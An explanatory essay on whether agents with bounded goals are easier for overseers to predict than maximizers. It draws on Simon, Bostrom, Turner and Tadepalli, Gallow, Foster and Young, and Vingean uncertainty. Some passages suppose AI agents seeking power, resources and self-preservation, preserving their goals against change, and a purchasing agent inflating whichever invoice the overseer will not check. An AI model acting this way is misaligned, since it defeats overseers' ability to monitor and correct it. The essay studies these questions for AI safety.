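# Are agents with bounded goals easier to predict than maximizers?

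## What predicting an agent means, and what makes a goal bounded

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a shopper, a firm, a chess program, or an AI system that orders stock for a warehouse. Researchers in both fields describe agents by their goals, partly so that they can try to predict what the agents will do. How well that works depends on how the agent pursues its goal. Some agents look for the best option, while others stop at one that is good enough or miss the best one because they cannot find it. Researchers disagree about which of these agents is easiest to predict.

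The disagreement matters in practice to an overseer, the person or institution responsible for an AI system. The overseer must anticipate what the system will do and decide beforehand what it may access, which of its actions need human approval, and what to monitor afterwards.

If a system optimizes, meaning that it always takes the best option for its goal, an overseer who knows the goal and the situation can in principle work out what it will do. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) gives the example of a business that maximizes profit. An observer who knows only that about the business can often predict how it will change its prices when a government taxes its sales.

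The opposite hope is that the system optimizes weakly or not at all, and so stays close to behaviour that people have seen before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, took this approach in *New paper* (2015), which recommends a design partly because it steers an agent toward "safer and more predictable strategies". It is not obvious which hope is better, partly because people use both "bounded" and "predict" to mean several different things.

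### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option it expects to score highest on its goal. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, called the base distribution, such as the actions human workers take and how often they take each one. It ranks these actions by its goal and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top tenth. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor devised this design, which MIRI recommended and describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

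The satisficer is by far the oldest alternative to the maximizer. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of the textbooks, who could attach a pay-off to every possible outcome of every option and rank them all. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed drastically simplifying the pay-off to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The agent first picks out a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. When it finds one, it can stop. The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", came a year later.

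This method can save a lot of effort. Simon tried it by hand on two middle-game chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations of sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position.

A satisficer's threshold can change. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, identify two elements in Simon's model: search, and an "aspiration level" that the agent can adjust as it goes. A house-hunter who has seen ten disappointing houses, for example, starts to accept houses they would have rejected earlier. So even a careful estimate of a satisficer's threshold may be out of date. Simon (2018), in *Satisficing*, a dictionary entry on the idea, grants that satisficing theory may describe actual choices better than optimizing theory does, but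 with less predictive power.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

Simon himself raised an objection to his house-seller example. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the seller's minimum, but any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that the two-valued pay-off may be a useful approximation to a finer one, in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Both answers are compatible with a seller who still wants more money.

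Suppose three people each sell a house for $16,000. Anna owes a debt of $15,000 and has no use for more than that. Ben would like more but has decided to take the first acceptable offer. Carla wants the highest price on the market but has no way to find the buyer who would pay it. A neighbour who saw only the three sales could not tell the sellers apart, though their differences matter a good deal for what they would do next time.

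Anna has a *bounded goal*, one that an agent can fully meet, such as reaching a set amount. Once the goal is met, having more brings no gain. Ben has *limited effort*, a limit on how hard an agent searches for better options, whatever its goal. Writers on AI safety also call this mild or soft optimization. Carla has *limited ability*. She lacks the information, time or computing power to find the best option. Choice under such limits is usually called bounded rationality.

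Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, draws part of this distinction for people by separating satisficing, a way of pursuing ends, from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. A person can satisfice without being moderate, for example by setting their threshold at being a millionaire by thirty. A person with moderate wants can also optimize, if the bundle of goods that would satisfy them most is small.

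Schmidtz also warns against treating satisficing as optimization that accounts for the effort of searching. An optimizer that accounts for this effort stops looking when the expected gain from looking further is worth less than the effort. A satisficer stops because the option it has is good enough. They may stop at the same place, but they need different information to decide, and so does an observer trying to predict them. The observer needs to know the satisficer's threshold and the order in which options turn up, but for the optimizer needs to know its estimate of everything it has not yet seen.

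A bounded goal does not necessarily limit an AI system's effort, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a system's goal is to have 500 crates in a warehouse by Friday, and extra crates have no value to it. If the system is a maximizer, it will still prefer a plan with a 99.99% chance of success to one with a 99.9% chance. It may order backup shipments in case a delivery goes astray, recount the stock in case a count was wrong, and continue for as long as more work improves the odds at all. An agent can also limit its effort while pursuing an unbounded goal. For example, a quantilizer can have the goal of making as much profit as possible and still not search for the most profitable action.

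Limited ability differs from both. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 computer science paper, Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected score, given what it has learned so far. They point out that no such agent exists outside trivial settings, because computing the best action takes time. A chess program guaranteed to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore study agents that do as well as possible with the computing resources they have. Such an agent may want as much as it can get and try as hard as it can to get it, even though its computing resources limit how well it does.

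Most of the evidence about predictability concerns agents with limited ability, because humans, firms and every AI system built so far sometimes miss the best option. In Simon's account, the real economic actor accepts good-enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". A finding that such actors are easy or hard to predict does not carry over directly to a very capable AI system whose goal has a ceiling. An experiment on bounded goals themselves would have to hold ability and effort fixed and change only the goal. Observing everyday human choices almost never allows that, for the same reason that the neighbour could not tell Anna from Carla.

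### Outcome, means and what an agent will not do

Simon's 1955 model distinguishes between the actions open to an agent, the states of affairs that may follow, and the pay-off. An overseer can therefore try to predict the outcome an agent brings about, or the means, which are the actions it takes to bring that outcome about.

An agent's result can be much easier to predict than its actions. In a story from Schmidtz's paper, Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house before he started looking, and resolved to buy the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it. A friend who had read the list could have predicted with great confidence that Rosenberg would end up in a house with at least 85% of the features, but would have had no idea which house or street without also knowing the order of the viewings. The gap may be wider still with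 very capable agents, and being more certain of such an agent's result than of its next action is called Vingean uncertainty.

An overseer often cares less about either than about what the agent will *not* do. A company that lets software choose its suppliers may not care which of two reputable ones it picks, but needs to be certain that the software will not pay a bribe or exceed the budget. A negative forecast like this can be firm while the others are vague. If the software has no access to the company's reserve account, the overseer knows that the software's own payments will not empty it, even with no idea what the software will buy.

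### Surprise and entropy

To compare agents, we can use a measure from information theory of how wrong a forecast turns out to be. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred, the surprise is −log₂ *p*, in bits. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads, so the surprise when it does is 1 bit. A fair die has probability 1/6 of showing a four, so the surprise is 2.58 bits. The surprise is zero if the forecaster gave the outcome probability 1 and infinite if the forecaster gave it probability 0.

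Entropy is the average surprise under the best possible forecast. To compute it, multiply the surprise of each possible result by its probability and add up:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

For the fair coin this gives 1 bit and for the fair die 2.58 bits, since every face is equally surprising. A loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. A forecaster's average surprise can be higher than the entropy but never lower. Someone who believes the loaded coin is fair averages 1 bit of surprise per toss. Someone who notices the bias but overrates it, giving heads a 99% probability, averages 0.68 bits, because the tails that come up one time in ten carry 6.64 bits each, which outweighs the reduced surprise on heads.

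The entropy also depends on the question. It is 2.58 bits for predicting which face a fair die will show, but only 0.65 bits for predicting whether it will show a six, because the forecaster no longer has to distinguish the other five faces. Similarly, an overseer who asks only which outcome an agent will bring about does not have to distinguish the ways it could get there.

### A purchasing agent with 1,000 plans

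Suppose a company lets an AI system buy its supplies. For a given order there are 1,000 possible plans, each a combination of supplier, quantity and delivery date, and human buyers choose each plan equally often. The 400 most profitable plans meet the company's target, and the other 600 fall short. The most profitable plan exploits an error in a supplier's price list that the overseer has not noticed.

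The simplest agent to consider here is a human-like buyer, a system that copies the human pattern and so takes each plan with probability 1/1,000. The overseer can forecast the means no better than by guessing at random among the 1,000 plans. Whichever plan the buyer takes, the overseer's surprise is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, about the same as for the results of ten fair coin tosses.

The buyer has a 40% chance of meeting the target. Success carries 1.32 bits of surprise and failure 0.74, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74, or 0.97 bits. That is far below 9.97 bits, but the comparison overstates how much the overseer knows, because a yes-or-no question can't have an entropy above 1 bit and 0.97 is nearly the maximum. The overseer knows little about which plan the buyer will take and hardly more about whether it will succeed.

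The overseer's most reliable predictions are about what this buyer will not do. The chance that the buyer takes the plan with the pricing error is one in a thousand, even though the overseer does not know that the error exists. But across a thousand independent orders of this kind, the chance that the buyer takes that plan at least once is 63%.

Each of these numbers depends on the forecaster's information as well as on the buyer, because "the best possible forecast" means the best one available to someone with certain information. Suppose that each human buyer rotates among ten favourite plans, and that the 1,000 plans are equally popular overall only because buyers have different favourites. If the system copies one particular buyer, an overseer who knows which buyer it is and knows the ten favourites faces 3.32 bits of surprise about the plan. An overseer who knows only the overall pattern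 still faces 9.97 bits. Or suppose the system picks its plan by a fixed secret formula. Its programmer can then predict the plan perfectly, while the choice looks random to everyone else.

Simon wrote in 1959, as quoted by Artinger and colleagues, that predicting an adaptive organism in a complex and fast-changing environment requires knowing a great deal about its internal structure as well as its goals. Prediction also depends on knowledge of the environment, which is why the example includes a pricing error. An overseer who ranks the 1,000 plans by profit will get the top of the ranking wrong. This hardly matters if the buyer is equally likely to choose any plan on the list, but it matters a great deal if the agent picks from the top.

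There are five competing views about which agents an overseer can best predict. The view most associated with economics is that a maximizer's goal and situation are enough to predict what it will do. Some writers on advanced AI accept half of this. They think a more capable agent's results can be predicted, but not its methods. Others think limited agents are easier to predict because they follow simple rules that an observer can learn. Critics of bounded goals reply that when many different actions would fully meet a goal, knowing the goal does not reveal which one the agent will take. Finally, some think an overseer should seek reliable limits on what an agent may do rather than predictions of what it will do, because the limits are more useful.

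## The case that a maximizer's goal is enough to predict it

Simon explains why an economist can predict a profit-maximizing firm's response to a tax without studying how the firm makes decisions. He compares this to guessing from the snow that many Arctic animals have white fur. Someone who knew nothing else about the animals could make that guess by assuming that they hunt or hide from one another, that they do it largely by sight, and that natural selection has had time to work on them. Simon separates a thing's "inner environment", its materials and organization, from its "outer environment", the surroundings in which it works. If the inner environment is good enough for the job, an observer can mostly ignore it, just as someone reading a clock can ignore whether a weight or a battery drives it.

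A system's internal structure starts to affect its behaviour when it can't meet the demands of the task. In ordinary use a bridge is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about the strength of its materials only when someone overloads it. Similarly, if an electric motor can reverse as fast as its task requires, we learn only about the task by watching it. If the task requires a faster reversal than the motor can manage, its behaviour begins to depend on its own electrical and mechanical limits.

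The main reason to expect a maximizer to be easy to predict is that the better an agent is at finding the best option, the less an observer needs to know about how it finds it. To predict a poor optimizer, the observer has to know its goal, its surroundings and also the particular ways it falls short.

### The ant on the beach

Simon's best-known illustration is in *The Psychology of Thinking*, another chapter of the same book. An ant walks home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Simon sketches the path and imagines showing it, unlabelled, to a friend. The friend might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, the course of a boat sailing upwind among islands, or even a student's search for a geometry proof.

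An ant's path home across a beach is complicated, but Simon argues that the complication comes from the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. A small robot with the same home and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it cannot climb, might take much the same path. Simon proposes that the ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and then proposes the same about human thinking.

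To predict where Simon's ant will walk, an observer needs a map of the beach as well as the ant's goal. To predict a person in the same way, an observer may need to know much of what that person has learned, because Simon counts memory as part of the environment to which a person's thinking adapts.

The ant is also not a maximizer. It can't see far ahead, and Simon notes that it is easy to trap into long detours. An ant that knew the whole beach and wanted the shortest way home would avoid those detours, and anyone with the same map could work out its route without knowing anything else about ants. To predict the real ant, we also need to know how far it can see.

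### Asking what the agent ought to do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this kind of prediction into a general method, which he called the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has observed, and then what it ought to want. The observer predicts that the system will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a system from the laws of physics, or from what its parts are designed to do.

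Chess programs were one of his examples. A person playing against a strong program can't trace its calculations during the game, but they can ask what the best reply to their move would be and expect the program to play it. If the program can safely capture an undefended queen, the prediction is easy. But if a bug makes the program ignore queens, this method fails, and the person needs to know about the bug to predict the move.

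In the example of the purchasing agent with 1,000 possible plans, the human-like buyer left the overseer with 9.97 bits of surprise about which plan it would choose. Now suppose the company replaces that buyer with a maximizer, and the overseer knows the full and correct ranking of the plans by profit. If one plan is more profitable than all the others, the overseer gives it probability 1, the maximizer chooses it, and the surprise is 0 bits. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about how the software searches for the best plan.

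The ranking has to be correct, though, and in this example the most profitable plan exploits a pricing error that the overseer has missed. If the overseer is certain that some other plan is best, their surprise is infinite. A more cautious overseer might give that plan a 90% chance and divide the remaining 10% equally among the other 999. When the maximizer exploits the pricing error, this overseer's surprise is 13.3 bits, more than the 9.97 bits for the human-like buyer. Both overseers can still correctly predict that the maximizer will meet the company's profit target.

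### Predicting without the exact goal

Overseers rarely know an AI system's complete ranking of outcomes. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that they can still predict what it will pursue, even if it is far more intelligent than any human. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so overseers can't assume that a very intelligent system will want what humans want. But he gives three other ways to predict its aims.

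One basis for predicting a system's goal is its designers' competence. If they can give the system a stable goal of their choosing, an observer who knows what they want can predict what it will pursue, perhaps before anyone has built it. Another basis is inheritance, since a digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

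The last is *convergent instrumental reasons*, which are reasons to pursue things useful for almost any goal. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist and keeps the same goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources usually help too. Bostrom expects this kind of prediction to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

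He also applies the argument to bounded goals. Like the warehouse system that kept recounting its crates, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count, if it has nothing better to do and the extra checks don't interfere with anything it cares about.

Bostrom writes that convergent reasons do not imply "that the agent's behavior is easily predictable", because a superintelligent agent could find ways of pursuing resources that no human has thought of. An overseer might correctly expect an agent to seek money without knowing how it will get it.

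### A theorem about counting options

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either an apple or a cherry. Suppose an agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders, and the observer does not know which. For each order, the table shows what a maximizer would choose and how likely a satisficer is to choose fruit if it picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

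| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximizer's choice | Satisficer's chance of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | 100% |

The maximizer avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. Whenever a set of values leads it to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's leads it to fruit instead.

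The general theorem starts with a decision procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of values, and gives the probability that the agent chooses an outcome from any given set. A is one set of outcomes, such as the ghost, and B is another, such as the two fruits. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are *n* ways of rearranging the setting that each make B more likely than A. The procedure must allow every rearranged setting, and two different rearrangements must never produce the same setting, even from different starting settings.

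Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is *n*-retargetable, then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. They do this by matching each setting that favours A with *n* settings that favour B, so that no two settings that favour A share a match. An agent that goes to the ghost under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

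The theorem covers many agents that don't maximize, including agents that choose the worst option, agents that choose better options with higher probability, and satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options. It also covers quantilizers if the base distribution gives every option the same probability. A quantilizer based on human behaviour would usually not meet that condition, because people do some things much more often than others.

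Because the theorem also covers agents that don't maximize, it is weak evidence that maximizers in particular are predictable. In the Pac-Man example, the satisficer always chooses fruit under two of the six preference orders and chooses it half the time under the other four, so its average chance of choosing fruit is two-thirds. The average is the same for a maximizer and for an agent that ignores its values and picks one of the three outcomes at random. An observer who considers all six orders equally likely therefore has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will choose fruit, for any of the three agents. Maximizing makes an agent easier to predict only once the observer learns something about its values.

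Ability matters when the options are hard to reach. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen and wanted to finish on its favourite would leave the room under most goals. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to get out, so no change to its rewards could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget and so show these tendencies more strongly.

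An observer also has to know whether the agent's goal ranks actions or their outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose only going down avoids death. If the agent's goal ranks the five moves themselves, most possible goals will make it choose one of the other four. If its goal ranks where it ends up later, most will make it go down, because staying alive lets it reach more places.

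### Gallow's objection

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom confuses what would be useful to an agent with what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people get what they want, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

To test the claim about what agents will pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Its desires assign a score to each way the world could turn out, and it chooses the act with the highest expected score. We expect the same score on average for every world, we think each score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and we treat the scores as independent of one another. Gallow proves that for any two acts in a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either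 one.

Gallow shows that when there are three or more acts and the numbers follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected score is the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities *pᵢ*. If the number for each result has standard deviation σ, the expected score has standard deviation σ√(Σ*pᵢ*²), which is σ for an act with one certain result but only σ/2 for an act with four equally likely results. Acts with certain results therefore tend to have more extreme scores, both good and bad, which makes them more likely to have the best score and be chosen.

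The effect can be very small. In Gallow's example, the agent would choose among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The entropy of that choice is 1.576 bits, compared with 1.585 bits if all three were equally likely. So if an observer knows nothing about the agent's desires, learning that it is perfectly rational reduces their uncertainty about this choice by less than a hundredth of a bit.

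Gallow finds that an agent making a sequence of decisions also leans toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and toward acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the tendency to keep the same desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at.

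Gallow disagrees with Turner and Tadepalli partly about what counts as one outcome. In the Pac-Man example, fruit is twice as likely as the ghost because there are two fruits and one ghost. If we divided Pac-Man's death into a hundred outcomes, say by what happens elsewhere in the maze afterwards, and the agent could choose among them, most goals would favour dying. Gallow prefers to describe outcomes in enough detail that the agent can care about the act itself as well as what follows. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to take time off to gather resources.

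But a choice between single acts leaves out much of what makes resources useful. Money is valuable to people with very different goals because they can decide later what to spend it on. Gallow's result about keeping choices open captures some of this, and Gallow accepts that doing so can overlap with seeking resources in particular decisions.

Neither model describes an overseer's position very well, because an overseer usually knows something about what the system was built for. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a system's desires are drawn at random, but considers it a fair objection that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Knowing what a system was trained for can be far more useful to an overseer than knowing a tendency that holds across all possible goals.

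### Ties and uncertainty about the goal

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer knows the agent is a maximizer but isn't sure what it maximizes. The overseer gives a 50% chance to profit, 30% to low cost and 20% to fast delivery. If each goal has a different best plan, the overseer has 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the plan, compared with 9.97 bits for the human-like buyer. If the same plan is best for profit and low cost, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits. A rough idea of the goal can therefore be very useful, provided the real goal is on the overseer's list. These figures don't measure how much damage a small error about the goal can do, which matters most when the agent searches extensively.

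An overseer who knows a maximizer's goal perfectly still can't predict from the goal alone how it will choose between tied options. If three plans tie for most profitable, an overseer who knows nothing else has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the choice. To do better, the overseer has to know something about the software, for example that it searches suppliers in alphabetical order and keeps the first of the best plans it finds. Simon's bridge reveals its materials when it is overloaded, but a maximizer can reveal its inner workings even on an easy task, if the task has several equally good solutions.

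Options rarely tie exactly when every cent counts toward the goal, but they often do when the goal is bounded and many of them fully meet it.

### When the best play is random

In some games, an agent does best by being hard to predict. In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. If the pennies match, B pays A a dollar, and otherwise A pays B a dollar. If A favoured heads, B could win more often by playing tails. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose heads and tails with equal probability. An observer who knows both players' goals can predict these probabilities exactly, but each player's choice still carries 1 bit of surprise in every round.

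Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that rational players can fail to learn even the probabilities of each other's moves, which may be all that anyone can reasonably ask of a prediction. They change the prizes in matching pennies. If both play heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both play tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the pennies don't match, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like their own prizes but not how much the other player likes theirs.

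Suppose they play once a day, each thinking only about the next round, and for ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A predicts that B will play tails, so A plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. No pair of definite choices lets both players predict correctly, so at least one of them must be planning to choose at random.

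A rational player will choose at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young suppose that, after ten rounds, B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if B's values for the four possible results, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, give heads and tails equal expected values. If B's values come from a continuous range, the chance of exact equality is zero. The same is true after any other history of play, so in every round at least one player's prediction is substantially wrong.

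Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who think about the future. It has the following conditions:

- Two players repeat a game forever. Each has finitely many actions and sees everything both have done. Before small changes to the payoffs, the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both players use all their actions with some probability.
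- Before play begins, an independent random amount changes each payoff once. These amounts come from a continuous distribution over a sufficiently small range. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own actual payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational. At every point they maximize their expected payoff from then on, given their predictions, and they may discount future payoffs at any rate.
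- The players learn about each other only from observed actions. They may start with any beliefs and use any learning rule.

Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and the ones the opponent actually uses shrinks to zero over time. A player can therefore make occasional bad predictions and still count as learning, as long as they become rare enough. Play also fails to settle close to equilibrium. For games in general, with normally distributed changes to the payoffs, Foster and Young prove only that this failure has a positive probability.

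An earlier result by Kalai and Lehrer seemed to point the other way. They showed that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Foster and Young, following Nachbar, reply that this condition can be very hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other is flipping a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Both beliefs will be wrong, because each player will almost always have a definite best choice and will play it for certain, heads on some days and tails on others, instead of flipping a coin.

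The theorem is about players predicting each other, which can be much harder than predicting them from outside the game. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour may be quite regular. For example, if each player in matching pennies assumes that the other will keep to their past frequencies, and plays the best response, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium ones. An observer who also knew both players' payoffs and learning rules could calculate each definite choice in advance.

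Sometimes the overseer is also a player in the game. Suppose an overseer has time to check one of two invoices each week, and a purchasing agent that profits from overcharging must decide which one to inflate. The agent wants to inflate the one the overseer won't check, so this is a version of matching pennies. If the overseer learns about the agent only by watching what it does, and the theorem's other conditions hold, at least one of them will never learn to predict the other. The theorem does not apply if the overseer can inspect the agent's payoffs or read its plan before it acts.

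## The case that a stronger agent's results can be foreseen but not its methods

To predict a maximizer's actions from its goal, an observer has to be able to find the best option. But people usually build a capable system because they can't find the best option themselves. Some writers on advanced AI therefore expect to become more confident of an agent's results, and less confident of how it will achieve them, as the agent becomes more capable.

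The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who met the problem in his own work. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work that covers AI safety, quotes his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but can't invent plans for the character that are beyond the author's own ability.

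### Vinge's principle

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If an amateur could predict, without a computer, the move Deep Blue would make in any position, they could play those moves themselves and be as strong as Deep Blue. No amateur is that strong, so no amateur can predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided to build a program that played chess better than they did.

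In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict those decisions, they could make the same ones and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The proof rules out perfect prediction but leaves open how good an imperfect forecast can be. An amateur who predicted nine of Deep Blue's moves in ten could still lose every game because of the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can beat chance, but how often people correctly guess a chess move has to be found by experiment. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because two equally strong players often prefer different moves. Playing as well as Deep Blue would therefore not be enough to predict it.

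### What an observer needs to know to foresee a result

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city. He needs to know only that the friend wants to get him to his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

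A strong chess engine's win can be much easier to predict than its next move. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* puts the rating of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, at 3,700, compared with the human record of 2,882. In theory, that gives it odds of 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. At those odds, a Stockfish win carries 0.014 bits of surprise, while its next move carries 4.32 bits if an observer thinks 20 moves are equally likely. The essay also argues that Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human, though it can still be nearly certain to win.

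But a strong agent's result is not always easy to foresee. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides. An amateur watching that match could not have predicted the moves, because Deep Blue was much better than the amateur, or the winner, because Deep Blue was not much better than Kasparov. Even when a system is better than its overseer, the overseer can be confident of its result only if the system is also very good relative to the difficulty of its task.

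### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An observer can predict a game's result without being able to predict a player's moves. Arbital explains how this is possible by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities, so if you give one move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

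Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But you still expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue has no information about chess except your own guesses and often plays a move you think is poor.

A simplified game shows how this can happen. Suppose each player must survive 40 turns. Each turn offers two moves, one safe and one losing, and you can't tell which is which, so you give each a probability of 1/2. Deep Blue can identify the safe move, so it always survives. RandomBlue survives all 40 turns with probability (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Yet each move by either player carries 1 bit of surprise for you.

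The two forecasts match only because you can't calculate the game to the end. Someone who could do that would know which move was safe and be certain that Deep Blue would play it.

The meaning of an unexpected move also depends on who plays it. Suppose your opponent gives up its queen, which you had thought would be a blunder. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and you expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, it has calculated that the move is better than every alternative, including the one you thought was best. The move is probably much stronger than you realized, so you expect to lose more quickly.

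### The purchasing agent again

Suppose the company with 1,000 possible purchasing plans installs a maximizer whose goal is profit, and the overseer doesn't know how to rank the plans. But the overseer knows that human buyers meet the target on 40% of orders, so at least one plan must meet it, and the most profitable plan must meet it too. The overseer can therefore be certain that the maximizer will meet the target.

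The overseer still has to give each plan a probability of 1/1,000, so the maximizer's choice of plan carries 9.97 bits of surprise, the same as the human-like buyer's. The human-like buyer is in effect this overseer's RandomBlue. Replacing it with the maximizer reduces the uncertainty about the outcome from 0.97 bits to zero but doesn't change the uncertainty about the plan.

Being certain of the outcome helps an overseer predict the plan a little, if they can tell which 400 plans meet the target. They can then rule out the other 600, which leaves log₂ 400, or 8.64 bits, of uncertainty. Seeing the target met afterwards adds no information. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines backward predictive uncertainty as how uncertain an observer remains about an agent's internal state and actions after seeing the outcome. It can be high even when each action leads to a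 completely predictable result.

Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, offers a formal way to tell the two buyers apart without predicting either. Write C₁ for the choice an observer would make from a set of options A when pursuing some goal, and C₂ for the agent's choice. The observer regards the agent as pursuing that goal if

C₁(A | C₂(A) = *a*) = *a*

This means that an observer with the same goal who learned that the agent had chosen *a* would also choose *a*. For example, an overseer who cared only about profit would copy the maximizer's plan after learning what it was, but would have no reason to copy the human-like buyer's plan, because the buyer chooses good and bad plans equally often.

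Demski also defines a stricter version, in which the observer judges by their own goals. The maximizer can fail this version because its plan exploits an error in a supplier's price list. An overseer who wants to keep that supplier might not choose the plan even knowing it was the most profitable.

### Side effects lie in the means

The company in this example can be certain of its profit and still lose a supplier. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* concludes that people won't be able to predict the harmful side effects of a superintelligence's actions. Yampolskiy adds that most ways to reach any desirable state of the world are unsafe or have bad side effects.

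Yampolskiy does not prove this last claim, and counting the possible ways wouldn't show which one an agent will take. In the purchasing example, the overseer gives the plan with the pricing error a probability of 1/1,000 for both buyers. That figure is accurate for the human-like buyer, but the maximizer is certain to choose the plan. Harmful plans can be rare and still be the ones a search for profit finds. This is one reason some researchers prefer a quantilizer.

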